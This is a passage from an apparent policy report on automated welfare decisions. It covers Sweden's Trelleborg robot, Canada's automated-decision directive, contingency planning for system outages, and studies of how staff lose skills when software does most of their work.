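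Some caseworkers did not welcome the change and thought that social services should keep responsibility for applications. One manager recalled staff asking whether they would still work directly with applicants. A politician told the researchers that this discontent had not affected the agency's work. The interviews do not show whether caseworkers who disagreed left.

### The fight over the source code

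Many applicants may not have known that software was making decisions. One caseworker told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that staff described applications as "read automatically" without saying that a robot managed them. A manager did not know how many people knew about the robot's role.

Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, was one of two outsiders who tried to find out more. He requested the source code under the country's long-standing right of access to official records. The municipality did not give it to him, so he appealed. In February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled in his favour. A Danish company had developed the software specifically for Trelleborg, which now owned it, so the court found that no supplier had a commercial interest to protect. It also concluded that giving Ramel the code would harm nobody.

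Journalists at the newspaper Dagens Samhälle then also asked for the code. The municipality forwarded their request to the Danish company, and the files reached the journalists without a security check. They contained names, personal identity numbers and information about older people's home care. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020), the disclosure affected hundreds of people, and the code did little to make the system easier to understand.

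Simon Vinge was chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers. In June 2018 he asked the municipality for "meaningful information" about how the software made decisions. Officials met him several times and showed him a short film. He then asked for screenshots of what caseworkers saw. After waiting almost a year, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who investigate public authorities. Trelleborg then sent him a picture of the bot's decision tree. By autumn 2020 the ombudsmen had still not answered him.

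Vinge's request was probably more useful to applicants than Ramel's. Someone who has lost 1,000 kronor wants to know which expense the software rejected, and few people could work that out from its code. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's top court likewise held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation.

His experience also matters for caseworkers, who would need a clear description of the bot's rules to take over from it. The long delay suggests that Trelleborg had no such description ready for outsiders, though staff who had helped build the bot may have understood it well.

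### Can a municipality delegate to a robot?

The legal doubt was whether a robot could exercise a municipality's power. AlgorithmWatch explains that under the Local Government Act, elected committees made the decisions and could delegate them to an employee. Because a robot is not an employee, Vinge and the union's chair, Heike Erkers, argued in January 2020 that Trelleborg's robot was acting illegally.

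The municipality regarded its automated decisions as lawful and binding. Its project leader could point to the official assigned to each case, and the municipality claimed that decisions based on the rules were correct. But that claim does not answer the union's objection, because someone or something without the authority to decide can still make a correct decision. The student thesis *Maskinerna är våra vänner, utan dem inget paradis* (Elmgren, 2020) also found that Swedish legislation lacked a framework for automated municipal decisions, although Trelleborg was already making them.

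Other municipalities were more cautious. Svensson surveyed all 290 in 2019 and found 16 that used automation for social assistance or were about to start. Only one let software make the final decision. She did not name it, but it was almost certainly Trelleborg. In the other 15, a caseworker had to handle both approvals and refusals.

Legal uncertainty may have been one reason for this caution. If so, it protected some caseworkers' jobs and kept them practising at least the last part of the decision, although a caseworker who receives a finished calculation can easily just approve it.

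Sweden amended the Local Government Act in 2022 to give municipalities a clearer legal basis for automated decisions. Municipalities that had kept people in the process mainly because the law was unclear now have less reason to do so, though Article 22 of the GDPR still requires suitable safeguards.

By 2024, about 10 percent of Swedish municipalities used this kind of software for social assistance, according to Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024) in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*. That would be about 29 of the 290. The figure includes municipalities whose software only supports a caseworker, so it does not show how many let a bot decide, as Trelleborg did.

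### Kungsbacka

Many social workers reportedly resigned in Kungsbacka, a municipality on Sweden's west coast, when it adopted the Trelleborg model in 2018. The number who left and their reasons are uncertain, but the timing makes it doubtful that they resigned because of a robot.

According to a complaint to IVO, the Swedish inspectorate for health and social care, Kungsbacka told people that their applications had to be completely correct now that it had introduced the Trelleborg model. Once the electronic application system was running, it would refuse applications with mistakes outright. Kungsbacka had therefore introduced the model before it had the electronic forms that a bot would need. Anyone who resigned at that stage was more likely objecting to the reorganisation, or to the stricter treatment of applicants, than to decisions a bot had already made.

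The "Trelleborg model" was mainly a way of organising the work, with quick decisions and a strong emphasis on jobs, so a municipality could adopt it without a bot. According to Svensson, only nine of the 14 municipalities in a national project to spread the model finished the project, and only a couple introduced automated decisions during it.

Kungsbacka replied to the inspectorate in November 2018 that the message had gone to people already receiving assistance and that its working methods complied with the law. If staff had followed the message literally, though, someone could have lost a month's support over a single wrong box. Trelleborg at least had a help desk for people who struggled with the form.

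Svensson's interviews elsewhere are another reason not to blame automation too quickly. Her union-supported study covered ten municipalities, some of which had seen high turnover or made all their staff apply for new posts. Managers in these municipalities attributed the turnover to the working environment, or said that people rarely stayed in social assistance work for more than a year or two. The managers had an interest in playing down resistance, but caseworkers also described benefits from the online forms, such as fewer calls asking when a payment would arrive.

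A municipality keeps much more manual capacity when its caseworkers move to other roles than when they resign. If Trelleborg's bot failed, the municipality could ask its job-support staff to decide applications again. Kungsbacka could not ask this of staff who had resigned and now worked elsewhere.

Kungsbacka launched a new online service for social assistance applications in March 2026, according to *Omsorg och hjälp*, the municipality's care and support page. This does not necessarily mean that software makes the decisions, since most of the 86 municipalities that took applications online in Svensson's survey had no bot.

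### Could Trelleborg return to manual decisions?

The latest interviews with Trelleborg's staff in Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen's studies date from August 2019. They give a fairly good picture of Trelleborg's manual capacity at that time, based on the four tests of training, records, authority and weekly cases. They cannot show how many people could take over today, or whether the same bot is still running.

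Unlike Australia's aged-care system, Trelleborg did not need a new law to put people back in charge. The law had always allowed employees to decide applications, and the town's caseworkers kept final responsibility for them.

Caseworkers would also have kept access to the records if the bot had been switched off, because it worked in the same case system they used. The files might have contained less evidence than before, because most applicants no longer sent receipts. A caseworker could have accepted the applicant's figures, as the bot did, or asked for proof and taken longer.

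Trelleborg probably had enough trained staff to teach others. Its remaining caseworkers still handled first applications, difficult refusals and appeals, and staff helped improve the software at monthly meetings. One manager told a conference in 2017, "One should not take away all knowledge about the decision process from the administration." This was a sensible policy, but it is unclear from the interviews how many of the job-support staff could still have decided an application without help.

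Svensson heard caseworkers in other municipalities worry about how they would keep their skills if they spent most of their time managing digital systems. In some places, vacancies had stayed unfilled, or the more skilled social work that automation was supposed to free up time for had stalled.

The number of cases they could decide in a week is the biggest unknown. The studies do not give enough information about the volume of applications and the time each one took. Some invented assumptions show how much the answer depends on them. Suppose that eleven caseworkers had just enough time for all the applications before automation:

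- If nothing but the staffing changed, the remaining three could handle 3 ÷ 11 = 27 percent of the work.
- If the simpler procedure halved the time per application and there were a quarter fewer applications, the work would need 11 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 4.1 caseworkers. Three could then handle 73 percent of it.

In the first case, Trelleborg would have needed eight people back from job support, and their coaching would have stopped. In the second, it would have needed only one or two, and it could probably have found them within days. The municipality could have found out which case was closer to the truth by switching off the bot for one monthly round and counting how many renewals its caseworkers finished.

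## What must be ready for the day the system stops?

An agency whose automated decision system stops needs staff who can decide at least the urgent cases, records they can open, legal authority to act and a rule about whose case comes first. These can take weeks or months to arrange, so the agency must prepare them in advance. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions require continuity plans, but only for systems in which a person already makes the final decision.

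### Outages, errors and orders

A system can stop because it breaks, because the agency discovers that its results are wrong, or because a court or regulator forbids its use. These events leave staff in quite different positions:

| | Outage | Discovered error | Order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong | The software doesn't run | The software runs but gives wrong results | The agency may not lawfully use the software |
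| Can staff open the records? | Perhaps not | Usually | Usually, though perhaps not the software's scores |
| Does a backup copy help? | Yes | Only if it predates the error | No |
| Do past decisions need checking? | Rarely | Yes | Often |
| When does it end? | When engineers restore the service | When the agency has corrected and tested the software | When the agency satisfies the court or regulator, or the law changes |

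A government agency may have to stop using an automated system that has no technical fault. Robodebt's computers worked, but the debts they calculated had no proper legal basis, so repairing or restoring the software would not have fixed the problem. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can temporarily or permanently ban an organisation from processing personal data in a particular way. In the United States, M-25-21 requires agencies to discontinue high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards.

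An appeal process does not help with any of these events, because it produces no first decisions. In an outage, claimants have no decision to appeal. After an error is discovered, people who have already been refused can appeal, but the caseworkers who handle their appeals are also needed for new claims. At the imaginary benefits agency, 85 reviews a week occupied a little over four caseworkers. The agency would badly need them elsewhere if the software stopped.

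### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs federal departments' use of technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement. This includes software that follows fixed rules, which the American memos and the EU's AI Act leave out. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system if it makes or supports a decision at any point in the process. But the directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so an older benefits system can fall outside it.

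Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system at one of four levels, which determine the safeguards. After the amendments of April 2023, the main requirements were:

| Level | Expected effects of a decision | Share of maximum score | Who may decide | Continuity plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | 0–25% | Software alone | Not required |
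| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software alone | Not required |
| III | High, possibly hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | Required |
| IV | Very high, often irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | Required |

The directive allows decisions at the two lower levels to be made "without direct human involvement," but requires a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels. Departments must also establish "system recovery strategies, business continuity plans, and other relevant security controls" in case the system is unavailable.

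It makes sense to plan more carefully for more serious decisions. But the result is that a department has to have a plan when people are already deciding every case, and doesn't need one when software decides alone. Suppose the imaginary agency's system is at Level III. The agency then needs 44 caseworkers so that a person takes part in every claim, as it did under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the software stops:

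- At Level III, 44 caseworkers can decide 880 claims a week, or 44 percent of the normal load.
- At Level II, 15 caseworkers can decide 300 claims a week, or 15 percent.

The Level II agency is in much more trouble, yet only the Level III agency has to have a plan.

The word "unavailable" is also ambiguous. It arguably covers a system that a department has switched off because of a mistake, but the surrounding text about recovery and security suggests the drafters were thinking of outages.

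Another clause requires departments to keep every released version of the proprietary software they use. If an update introduced an error, a department could go back to the previous version, but that would not help if the error had been there from the start.

### How a system reaches its level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department manages the risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of those 77 points has its risk score cut by 15 percent. If the level follows the reduced score, as the scoring rules imply, this can move a system down a level:

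88 ÷ 169 = 52 percent, which is Level III. But 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, and 74.8 ÷ 169 = 44 percent, which is Level II.

With the reduction, a department would no longer need to have a person make the final decision or to have a continuity plan. The tool groups its questions about managing risk under consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. None of these headings covers what happens when the system stops, so a department could probably get the reduction without planning for it.

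The reduction appears in published assessments. In one, Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a raw score of 54 for a Level II system and a current score of 46, which is 54 less 15 percent.

### What the published assessments show

Departments must publish their assessments, and many have. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists employment and transport agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among those that have used the process. But the published forms are poor evidence that continuity plans exist.

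One reason is that some important systems score too low to need a plan. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 30, which is Level I, to a machine-learning system used in Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. So some staff can do the calculation, but this doesn't show how many files they could recalculate in a week if everyone needed it.

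Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes a prototype AI assistant meant to help eliminate a backlog of pay cases. The assistant is at Level II, so the 2023 rules do not require a continuity plan. If the department came to depend on the assistant and then lost it, the work would return to a process that had already built up a backlog.

Even a Level III assessment would be little evidence that the department has a plan, because the form only lists the requirements for the system's level. To find out whether a plan exists, someone would need to see it or the results of a test.

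### From contingency plan to security policy

The Canadian requirement was originally worded more plainly. Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of an earlier version, describes a duty to have contingency plans and backup systems in case the automated system became unavailable. In 2022 the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* recommended aligning the wording with the Treasury Board's security policy, so the 2023 version called it "IT and business continuity management".

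In the autumn of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting the requirement, which by then looked like a security rule, to avoid redundancy with the Policy on Government Security. That argument is reasonable for backups and recovery, which a general policy can cover for all of a department's systems. It works less well for caseworkers, because a plan for restoring computers need not specify who will decide claims in the meantime, although the clause proposed for deletion didn't specify that either.

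Other parts of the proposal would have strengthened human involvement. Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), people could override decisions even at Levels I and II, and departments would record overrides and use them to find problems. A department that applied this seriously would have to keep a few people who could tell when a result was wrong.

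The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its public summary, the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, mentions better testing and more consistency with other policies, but not continuity plans. The directive's section numbers, as cited in the 2026 assessment tool, weakly suggest that the continuity requirement survived. They indicate three clauses between the one on gender-based analysis and the one on legal advice. The directive also had three there in 2023, including one on continuity, while the draft would have left two. However, the government could have replaced the continuity clause with a different one.

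### Restoring the computers

General security standards cover outages in detail. For example, the contingency planning section of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's list of security controls includes an alternate processing site, telecommunications services, system backup, recovery and a safe mode. Their stated purpose is to keep critical resources available and operations going in an emergency.

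American federal agencies follow a similar catalogue, SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also requires a contingency plan, training for the staff who carry it out, and tests. NIST's guide to contingency planning, SP 800-34, accepts manual processing to cover a disruption, though typically only a short one. It also advises agencies to work out how long they can tolerate the loss of a system. It is useful to work this out from a claimant's point of view too, because someone waiting for rent money may be able to tolerate only two days, even if the agency could manage for two weeks.

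These standards prepare an agency well for a flooded data centre. They help much less when it finds that its software has been refusing the wrong people, because last night's backup contains the same fault. An agency could recover its system within four hours in every test and still not know whether its staff can decide a claim without it.

The Australian ombudsman's guide comes closer to what claimants need. Under its standard, a suitably trained officer can make the decision manually, no matter why the system stopped. Like the Canadian and American texts, though, it does not specify how many officers there should be.

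### Two weeks without software

Suppose the imaginary agency's software stops for two weeks. Full manual service would take 100 caseworkers, and the agency has 15. Suppose also that five of these are new and have never decided a claim without the software's help, which leaves ten:

- Claims received: 2 weeks × 2,000 = 4,000
- Claims decided: 2 weeks × 10 caseworkers × 20 = 400
- Claims waiting: 4,000 − 400 = 3,600

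A long queue is unavoidable, but the agency can decide urgent claims first. Suppose 15 percent of claims are urgent, for example because the claimant is about to lose a home. (These are not the same 15 percent that the software normally leaves to people.) That makes 300 urgent claims a week, which 15 caseworkers could decide if they did nothing else. After two weeks, 3,400 claimants would still be waiting, but none of them would have an urgent claim. With only ten caseworkers, 200 urgent claims would also be waiting.

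Finding the urgent claims also takes time. If caseworkers spend three minutes reading each of the 2,000 claims that arrive in a week, the reading takes 100 hours, a third of the ten caseworkers' time. It is better for the application form to ask about eviction, medical costs and lack of food, so that a clerk can sort the claims without studying them.

Emergency payments would make a bigger difference. Suppose a caseworker can check someone's identity and basic circumstances in 15 minutes and pay a fixed sum while the full claim waits:

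300 urgent claims × 0.25 hours = 75 hours a week, and 75 ÷ 30 = 2.5 caseworkers.

The ten caseworkers could then help every urgent claimant and still have time to decide 150 claims in full each week. Some of the money would go to people who turn out not to qualify. The agency would have to decide whether to recover that money or write it off, and tell claimants its decision before they accept payment.

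The queue would also outlast the stoppage. If the claims left waiting are typical, the restored software can decide 85 percent of the 3,600 and leave 540 for people. But the 15 caseworkers are already fully occupied by the usual 300 a week. If each works three extra hours a week:

15 × 3 hours = 45 hours, which is enough for 30 claims, and 540 ÷ 30 = 18 weeks.

So a two-week outage could keep some people waiting for more than four months. If a court had ordered the stop and the software never came back, the queue would grow by 1,800 claims a week with ten caseworkers deciding claims.

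When an agency discovers an error in its software, it has to review past decisions as well as handle new claims. If the software had been wrong for ten weeks, it would have decided 17,000 claims in that time. Reconsidering them all would take 25,500 hours, or a year's work for 17 caseworkers. If the software uses fixed rules, the agency can often search its records for the cases that the faulty rule affected and reopen only those. It may be hard to tell which cases a fault in a learned model affected, so the agency may have to check many more.

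### When Michigan stopped

Michigan's unemployment agency had to stop the part of its MiDAS system that made fraud findings automatically because an error was discovered. People then made the new findings and reviewed the old ones. The agency could not simply repair the program and resume automatic findings, because the federal government had ruled out fraud findings made by software alone.

Michigan had an advantage that a benefits agency might lack, because some of its staff were already doing this work. Its investigators had made more than a third of the unappealed findings that the agency later reviewed. Those investigators were often wrong, but the agency did not have to recruit a whole workforce.

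The other advantage was that the software had been accusing people of fraud. When an agency stops making such accusations, honest claimants are better off immediately, even if nothing replaces the software. The agency may lose money to real fraud, but it has time to organise. When software that approves payments stops, people who depend on the money suffer almost at once. Michigan therefore shows that an agency can return a decision to people, but it is weak evidence that an agency could do so quickly for payments.

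It also took the agency 22 months to stop. An official who suspects a serious error will find it harder to switch the system off if there is no other way to decide cases. A plan should name the person who can order the stop and specify what evidence is enough.

### What to put in the plan

A credible contingency plan settles at least these matters before anything goes wrong:

| Part of the plan | What the agency decides in advance | What can happen without it |
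|---|---|---|
| Triage rules | Which claims come first, and which answers on the form identify them | Staff take claims in order of arrival, or help whoever phones most often |
| Offline forms | How people apply and prove their wages if online records are down | Claims arrive without the facts needed to decide them |
| Access to records | Where staff can read a recent copy of the files, kept apart from the decision software | Trained staff have nothing to work from |
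| Delegated authority | Which staff may decide claims and release payments, and up to what amount | Finished decisions wait for a signature |
| Emergency payments | The amount, the evidence required and the rules on repayment | Urgent claimants wait for a full decision |
| Re-entry of decisions | Who enters manual decisions into the system after it returns | The software decides the same claims again, or pays people twice |
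| Exercises | When staff practise, on which claims, and who counts the results | Nobody knows whether the rest of the plan works |

Staff's legal authority to make decisions is easy to overlook because it costs little. Australia's aged-care assessors, for example, could not take over in an outage unless the law let them set the funding level themselves. An agency can prepare a written delegation in an afternoon if the law allows one, but it may wait years if the law must be amended first.

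Someone has to enter the 400 manual decisions from the two-week stoppage into the system. At six minutes each, this would take 40 hours, more than a caseworker's whole week. The agency also has to mark those claims so that the software skips them when it starts processing the queue.

Most of the useful information comes from exercises. Managers can talk through an imaginary outage, which is cheap and may reveal that two departments both expect to use the same staff. But a discussion can't measure how many claims people can decide, so the agency has to give caseworkers a normal mix of claims, cut off their access to the software and count what they finish. The caseworkers should be whoever is on duty that day, because a team of the most experienced staff would make the plan look better than it is. A senior caseworker should also check a sample of the decisions, since people can work faster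 by being careless.

Suppose the imaginary agency tries this for a day with its ten caseworkers. At 20 claims a week each, they should finish 40. Instead they finish 24, because some of them have to look up rules they haven't applied for years:

- Real capacity: 24 × 5 days = 120 claims a week, not 200
- Waiting after two weeks: 4,000 − 240 = 3,760
- Caseworkers needed for 300 urgent claims a week: 300 ÷ 12 = 25, not 15

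The agency would then know that it needs 15 more caseworkers for urgent claims alone, and it would have learned this while the software could still decide everyone else's claims.

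## Can deciding a share of cases by hand preserve skill?

Deciding some ordinary cases by hand would probably help caseworkers keep the skills they need when the software stops, but nobody seems to have tested how many cases are enough. The closest evidence comes from pilots, doctors and experiments on forgetting. Officials in Germany and the United States already examine randomly chosen cases in full, but their purpose is to find errors.

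### How an office forgets

Caseworkers who stop deciding ordinary claims get out of practice. Newer staff may never learn how, because trainees usually start with simple claims and software now decides those. If a fifth of an agency's caseworkers leave each year, only about a third of the original group will remain after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent), and most of the staff may never have learned to decide claims by hand.

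Automation also changes the kind of claims that reach people. The imaginary benefits agency's software leaves its caseworkers 300 awkward claims a week. A caseworker who sees only those may become very good at disputed dismissals but slow at a simple claim from a laid-off shop assistant. She may also lose her sense of what a normal claim looks like, which helps her notice when something is wrong.

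Psychologists have often measured the first of these problems, disuse. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. The loss of skill was 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that gap would do worse than about 92 percent of people who had just finished training.

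After disuse, people retained skill better on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and better on tasks that depend on speed than on those that depend on accuracy. Work in benefits offices is cognitive and has to be accurate, so it is the kind of work where skill declined more. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another statistical summary of many studies, also links longer disuse and greater cognitive demands to greater skill loss.

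These figures may exaggerate how much skill an experienced caseworker would lose, since they measure decline from the level people reached in training and she may have ten years of practice. The estimate for long gaps is also shaky. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers far more evidence (1,344 results from 457 reports), criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps. But it covers skills with a physical component, so it can't show how quickly people forget benefit rules.

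Armies faced the problem of maintaining rarely used skills long before benefits agencies did. *The Doing* (2021), a review by the US research organisation MITRE, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, and that people working with automated systems may likewise need their manual skills rarely or never.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots are a better comparison than laboratory volunteers because they are experienced professionals and software now does most of their work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 hours' flying experience. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation while the researchers graded them and asked about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

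The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight without the computer that normally manages the route:

- Seven of the 16 misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't land must break off the approach.
- Six did not fly the published heading afterwards.
- Only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without any of the navigation errors that the researchers counted.

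All 16 had learned this kind of navigation thoroughly during their original training, and none still practised it.

The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so some of them may never have been very good at these tasks. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment that avoided this problem by training pilots until they were proficient, stopping them from flying for four months and testing them again. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

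Long experience does not seem to make up for a lack of recent practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The researchers did not assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also found that handling skills erode, a more pessimistic result than that of Casner and colleagues, perhaps because their earlier study counted only fairly large deviations.

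Casework is more like navigating a plane than handling its controls. A caseworker has to remember the steps, know which remain and notice when the facts don't fit. But she can look up a forgotten rule or ask a colleague, which is difficult for a pilot about to land, so losing skill would probably make her decisions slow more often than disastrous. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following the software attentively may preserve some skill. Caseworkers at the imaginary agency would miss any such benefit because, unlike pilots, they don't watch the automation work on its 1,700 claims.

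### Why the aviation regulator avoids quotas

*Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when their workload was low. The European regulator, EASA (2013), gave similar advice.

The FAA's current guidance, the non-binding circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises American airlines to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially whole flights. But it advises against quotas, such as at least ten hours a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) contained almost the same warning. The FAA prefers to let the captain judge when conditions are suitable for flying by hand.

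A rule that every reserve caseworker must decide four claims a week is also a quota, and no validated evidence supports it. This is a serious objection to the number but a weaker one to having a rule at all, because voluntary practice has its own problems. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator study, 11 switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp. Only two also switched off the display that shows them how to steer at least sometimes, none practised the older form of navigation, and the pilots later did worst at the skills they had practised least.

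Voluntary practice would probably fare even worse in a benefits office, because a manager with a growing queue has a good reason to postpone it every week. Deciding a claim by hand on a busy day also poses no safety risk, so there is less need to leave the timing to the caseworker's judgement.

### The colonoscopy study

Doctors in Poland appeared to become worse at finding precancerous growths without AI after they began using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

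*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Those in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is quite uncertain.

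It is also unclear whether AI caused the decline in detection. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to AI, so other differences between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the season, may explain it. If the centres preferred to use AI on certain kinds of patient, the patients examined without it would not be comparable with the earlier group. The researchers still found lower detection after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that the study involved a single AI system and very experienced doctors, and that experts responded by calling for regular practice without AI.

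The Polish figures raise a difficulty for that advice, however. The doctors were still working without AI some of the time:

648 ÷ 19 = 34 unassisted colonoscopies each in three months, or about 2.6 a week, compared with 3.2 a week before.

So if AI caused the decline, doing more than two unassisted examinations a week did not prevent it. Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors did only slightly less unassisted work than before. They may instead have got used to the AI showing them where to look. Caseworkers who switch between assisted and unassisted claims could develop a similar habit. For example, they might not look for undeclared wages because the software usually flags them.

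A later trial is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
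|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group's result after it was removed differed significantly from its result before. But this trial was not randomised either. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a modest decline.

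Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI completely, so any harm may have worn off. This would be reassuring for an agency that has lost its software permanently, but much less so for one facing a two-week outage, because the experienced doctors' examinations after the AI was removed took place, on average, about four months later than those with it.

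Colonoscopy is probably a poorer guide to casework than navigation is. Doctors search a moving image for something they may see only briefly, while a caseworker can reread a payslip. The doctors also carried out every examination themselves, with or without AI, whereas benefits software can take over a whole claim. Caseworkers may therefore lose more practice than either group of doctors did.

### German tax returns chosen at random

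Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code comes closest to a legal requirement that officials decide a share of cases by hand. Tax offices use software to look for risks in tax returns. If it finds none, the office can issue an assessment without an official knowing what the return contains. Since a 2016 reform, the law has required such a system to select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full.

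The law sets no percentage. The state's audit court, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, reports in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) that Rhineland-Palatinate used 3 percent, then reduced it to 2 percent from the 2018 tax year to match the other states. The state issues more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2 percent would be about 26,000.

The auditors found defects in 293 of 488 randomly selected assessments, or 60 percent, even though deciding cases by hand ought to give officials plenty of practice at examining ordinary returns from beginning to end. Some assessments were wrong, and in others the official had not investigated enough. The offices had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and often accepted doubtful commuting distances without a simple check.

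The officials examined the random cases no more thoroughly than the others. In ordinary cases they were supposed to deal only with the points that the software flagged, and they seem to have carried this habit over to the random ones. The number of cases that an agency sends to people is therefore a poor measure of how much practice they get, because a return can count towards the 2 percent when an official has only answered two flagged questions and has not examined the return itself.

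The state tax office replied that most of the cases predated training on how to treat the random selection, and that results had since improved. The auditors wanted clearer rules, including that officials should ask for the necessary receipts and not accept a figure just because it looked plausible. They also suggested that supervisors sign off these cases. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems. According to a document from Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, the state's finance ministry reported in 2022 that it had considered special quality-assurance teams for the random cases. The ministry said it would not pursue them because no state had evidence that they improved the work.

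None of this was meant to preserve skill. The random cases help the authorities find risks that the software misses, and the state tax office also hopes they will deter people from cheating. They can serve those purposes whether every official gets some of the cases or a few people examine them all, but the choice matters a lot if the same officials may one day have to manage without the software.

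### Quality control of US food benefits

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program also has officials reconstruct a random sample of cases. Federal rules require each state to sample households every month, including those that receive food benefits and those it has refused or cut off. For a household that receives benefits, a reviewer reads the file, normally interviews the household, verifies facts such as income and rent, and works out the correct benefit. Federal staff check some of these reviews. The results determine the state's payment error rate, which includes overpayments and underpayments, and a state with a high rate can owe the federal government money.

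Quality-control review is very good practice for the reviewers, but they are mostly not the people who decide claims. The rules exclude staff who already know the household or the decision, because people checking their own work may overlook mistakes. A state could therefore run an excellent quality-control programme while its ordinary caseworkers forgot how to calculate a benefit. That risk is limited at present because public employees still determine eligibility, so the samples mainly check decisions that people helped make.

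The reviewers would be valuable reserves in an outage if the state authorized them to decide claims. They could not later review their own decisions, so the state would need other reviewers for those claims.

No government appears to require its staff to decide a share of cases by hand to preserve their skills. But the German and American programmes show that agencies can pull random cases out of the normal process every month and pay people to examine them.

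### Sixty claims a week

Suppose the imaginary agency trains 15 reserve caseworkers, the number it found it lacked for urgent claims in an outage. They normally do other jobs, such as answering the phone or investigating fraud. Each also decides four ordinary claims a week by hand:

- 15 caseworkers × 4 claims = 60 claims a week, or 3 percent of the agency's 2,000
- 60 claims × 1.5 hours = 90 hours a week
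- 90 ÷ 30 = 3 full-time posts

If all 60 come from the 1,700 claims that the software would otherwise decide, they make up 3.5 percent of those.

In the agency's outage exercise, caseworkers who were out of practice decided 12 claims a week instead of 20. If deciding four claims a week by hand kept the 15 reserve caseworkers at full speed, they could decide 300 claims a week in an outage, compared with 180 without the practice. The agency would otherwise need six more full-time caseworkers to decide the extra 120 claims, and the manual share would cost half as much as employing them. The assumption that four claims a week is enough is optimistic, and the saving shrinks if practice preserves only part of the reserves' speed.

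The manual share also gives the agency a way to measure how often its software is wrong. Over 50 weeks, the reserves decide 3,000 claims. If the agency picks these at random and finds that the software would have got 5 percent wrong, the 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 3,000) = 0.0078, or about 0.8 percentage points.

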